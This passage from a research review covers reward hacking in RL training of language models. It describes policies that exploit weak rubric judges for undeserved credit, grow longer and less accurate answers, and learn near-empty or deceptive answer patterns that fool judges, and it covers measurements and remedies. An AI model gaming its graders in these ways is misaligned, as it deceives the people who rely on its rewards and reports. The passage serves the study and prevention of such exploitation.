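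It is less clear what determines how quickly a policy finds the errors. One theory is that a judge is harder to fool the further its ability exceeds the policy's. In a comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the theory. With only 12 pairings of judge and policy, the data cannot separate the effect of this advantage from that of the judge's own accuracy. All the judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning.

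### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurement of how quality changes as a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so the study used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. It then trained the policy on a proxy's score and used the gold model's score to measure whether the policy had really improved.

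The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain that the policy would make if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and the second is the loss from exploiting its errors.

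The gold score peaks where its slope, a − b·log d − b, is zero, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), e times as far. Since the divergence is d², the policy has lost its whole gain by the time the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148.

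Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so their peaks were higher and came later. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

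Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If errors are independent of quality and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

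The curve also appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the curve's general shape is better established than its logarithmic term.

The gold model is itself only a model, so the experiments measure how far a proxy departs from it but not how far either departs from what people want.

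### Counting undeserved credit

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit the judge on some criteria while making real progress on others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, separates the two by checking each newly credited criterion with a panel of three stronger judges that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

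The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge.

Every 25 steps, the study computed an exploitation rate:

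exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N.

The sums run over all criteria on a fixed set of 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. An invented medical rubric shows how the count works.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous check | Training judge, now | Panel members who credit it now |
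|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the patient to emergency care | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Asks about other medicines | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Explains the warning signs | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Says when to follow up | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the question about other medicines, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The warning signs don't count as an error because only two of the three panel members reject them. The last criterion is not included because its credit is not new.

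| Subject | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of newly credited weight was undeserved according to the panel. Larger policies, the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, had the same problem, with this share again starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

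The rate can rise even if the policy isn't collecting more false credit. When real progress stops, fewer new credits are deserved, so random changes in the judge's verdicts account for a larger share of them. The reward curves provide the missing evidence, because under the weak judge the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 scored the answers against criteria not used in training, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

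The panel also makes mistakes. Its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with expert labels, on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives. Each run used only one random seed.

#### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- The criterion had several parts, and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them (36.0%).
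- The judge credited something that the response only implied, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required (34.6%).
- The judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim (29.4%).

Suppose a criterion requires the response to name a drug interaction and explain why it is dangerous. Naming the interaction without explaining the danger would exploit the first kind of error, and a general remark about medicines would exploit the third.

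The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting a criterion with several parts into separate criteria might remove some errors of the first type, though the study did not test this.

#### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten responses per prompt, and calculated the average log-probability per token of those responses with and without the rubric. The signal is the average without the rubric minus the average with it.

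If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as training makes the policy's outputs more like those it would write with the rubric in view. When the gap stops closing, the policy has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, even if its training reward is still rising.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The responses written with the rubric in view were a good target because they scored well above what the policy reached in training. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 75% when the model could see the rubric, while no checkpoint trained with the weak judge exceeded about 38% without seeing it.

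### What a strong judge still misses

The panel's reward uses the same rubric as training, so it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the policy trained in medicine under the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

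| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. A better judge would not have prevented this, and combining the same labels differently would not have supplied the missing labels for errors and unwanted material.

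The rubric-free comparison may have exaggerated the effect because the judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which favours the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the size of the loss also depends on the questions.

### Predicting which mistake a policy will find

Some judges have accepted near-empty answers, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a training run that collapsed as a result. Testing a judge on a list of such answers shows which ones it accepts, but not which ones a policy will learn to write, because training can reinforce an output only after the policy has produced it.

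Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions. For each known pattern of empty or deceptive answer, they calculate its exposure before training:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it.

This is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn in each early training step. In one run with 256 responses per step, the figures for two patterns were as follows.

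| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

B fools the judge more easily, but the policy writes A more often, so it should collect rewards faster from A. The policy did exploit A first, at step 60. The forecast was step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153.

#### How the predictions did

The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seven judges that compared answers with a reference, and 14 patterns from earlier work. The untrained policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it to produce them at rates chosen independently of what the judges accepted. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in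 a row.

| Type of run | Runs with exploitation | First pattern predicted by exposure | By false-positive rate alone | By frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Exposure does not account for how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses. In the one blocked run where its prediction was wrong, the judge accepted the favoured pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary responses. The pattern therefore earned hardly more than the average response in its group, so GRPO gave it little reinforcement. A refined score that subtracts the average acceptance rate did no better in that run, but it separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones better across the core runs.

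A second wrong forecast was about whether exploitation would happen at all. On three judges not used to develop the method, predicting exploitation only when exposure was at or above 1.92 gave the right forecast in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, the top pattern had an exposure of 2.74, but the policy never exploited it.

Exposure also can't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then earn a positive advantage, provided the policy still writes it occasionally.

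#### Hard prompts and accurate judges

The policy exploited a pattern on hard prompts in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, and never on easy ones. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both. But they accepted only about a fifth of all responses on hard prompts, so GRPO's standardisation made each false pass worth about 2.6 times as much as on easy prompts.

The more accurate judge wasn't always the safer one. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three hard-prompt runs. The model it was fine-tuned from had an accuracy of 93.3%, and the policy exploited that model in only one run. Wang found that better judges were fooled less, but that study involved a different kind of mistake. Its policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which are common in any test on fixed responses. The planted patterns are so rare in ordinary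 responses that they barely affect measured accuracy.

The audit needs just 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one of these training runs generates. But it can only rank patterns that someone has already listed, and the evidence comes from a single small policy with planted patterns. No exploitation appeared within 300 steps in control runs without planted patterns.

### What the remedies achieved

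The most direct evidence supports using **stronger judges**. In the Scale AI runs, replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the final exploitation rate in medicine from 65% to about 20%. It also reduced the loss in overall quality, as graded by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best run, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

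Early stopping recovers less than using a stronger judge. Stopping the weak-judge run in medicine at its HealthBench peak would have avoided a 1.5-point drop, but the strong judge's peak was another 2.6 points higher. Across three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the log-probability gap gave a panel reward at most 0.13 points below that of the best checkpoint, while choosing by the training reward gave one 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Early stopping also requires a signal that covers the fault in question. The log-probability gap tracks progress on the rubric, so it would not have revealed the losses in accuracy and conciseness under the strong judge.

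**A KL penalty** worked much like early stopping in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalised policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty changed where training ended but not the trade-off between distance and quality, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The Scale AI runs all used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which restrains a policy very little, and exploitation under the weak judge still grew.

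**Ensembles** combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size that differed only in random seeds. The models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and reinforcement learning widened such disagreements.

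Suppose five models score a bad response at 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The one badly wrong model pulls the average up to 0.6. The median is 0.1, and subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −0.6, so either rule removes most of the incentive to produce the response. If all five models score the response near 2, no rule for combining the scores helps.

Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds outperformed those whose members shared a seed. But all the members shared some biases. Policies trained for factual summaries still made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles and KL penalties complement each other, since better reward models improved the score available at a given KL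 distance. Later variants, which *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys, reduce the computation by sharing most of the network between members or averaging their parameters.

The weak and strong rubric judges had similar error patterns, and the safety classifiers overlapped in their confident misses, which suggests that a second language-model judge will share many of the first one's mistakes. Wang's results are mixed. Wrong answers that policies had learned to use against the smallest Qwen judge fooled Llama-3.2-3B about as often as untrained policies' wrong answers did, or less often. But answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges raised Llama's error rate somewhat. Those policies had never trained against the Llama judge, and training with rewards from both judges would push a policy toward the errors the judges share.

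**Renewing the reward model** during training is another option. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy at each. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the formula for the gold score gives

k·(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)) = d·(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the benefit of renewal. It applies only to the loss from leaving the proxy's training region, since a is unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

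Held-out criteria reveal exploitation but do not prevent it. HealthBench revealed the late decline under the weak judge, and the rubric-free comparison revealed losses that the panel missed when it used the training rubric. These checks are most informative when both the judge and the criteria differ from those in the training reward, because changing only the judge leaves gaps in the rubric hidden. They become less informative each time a developer uses them to choose a checkpoint or adjust the reward, because this favours policies that happen to do well on them.
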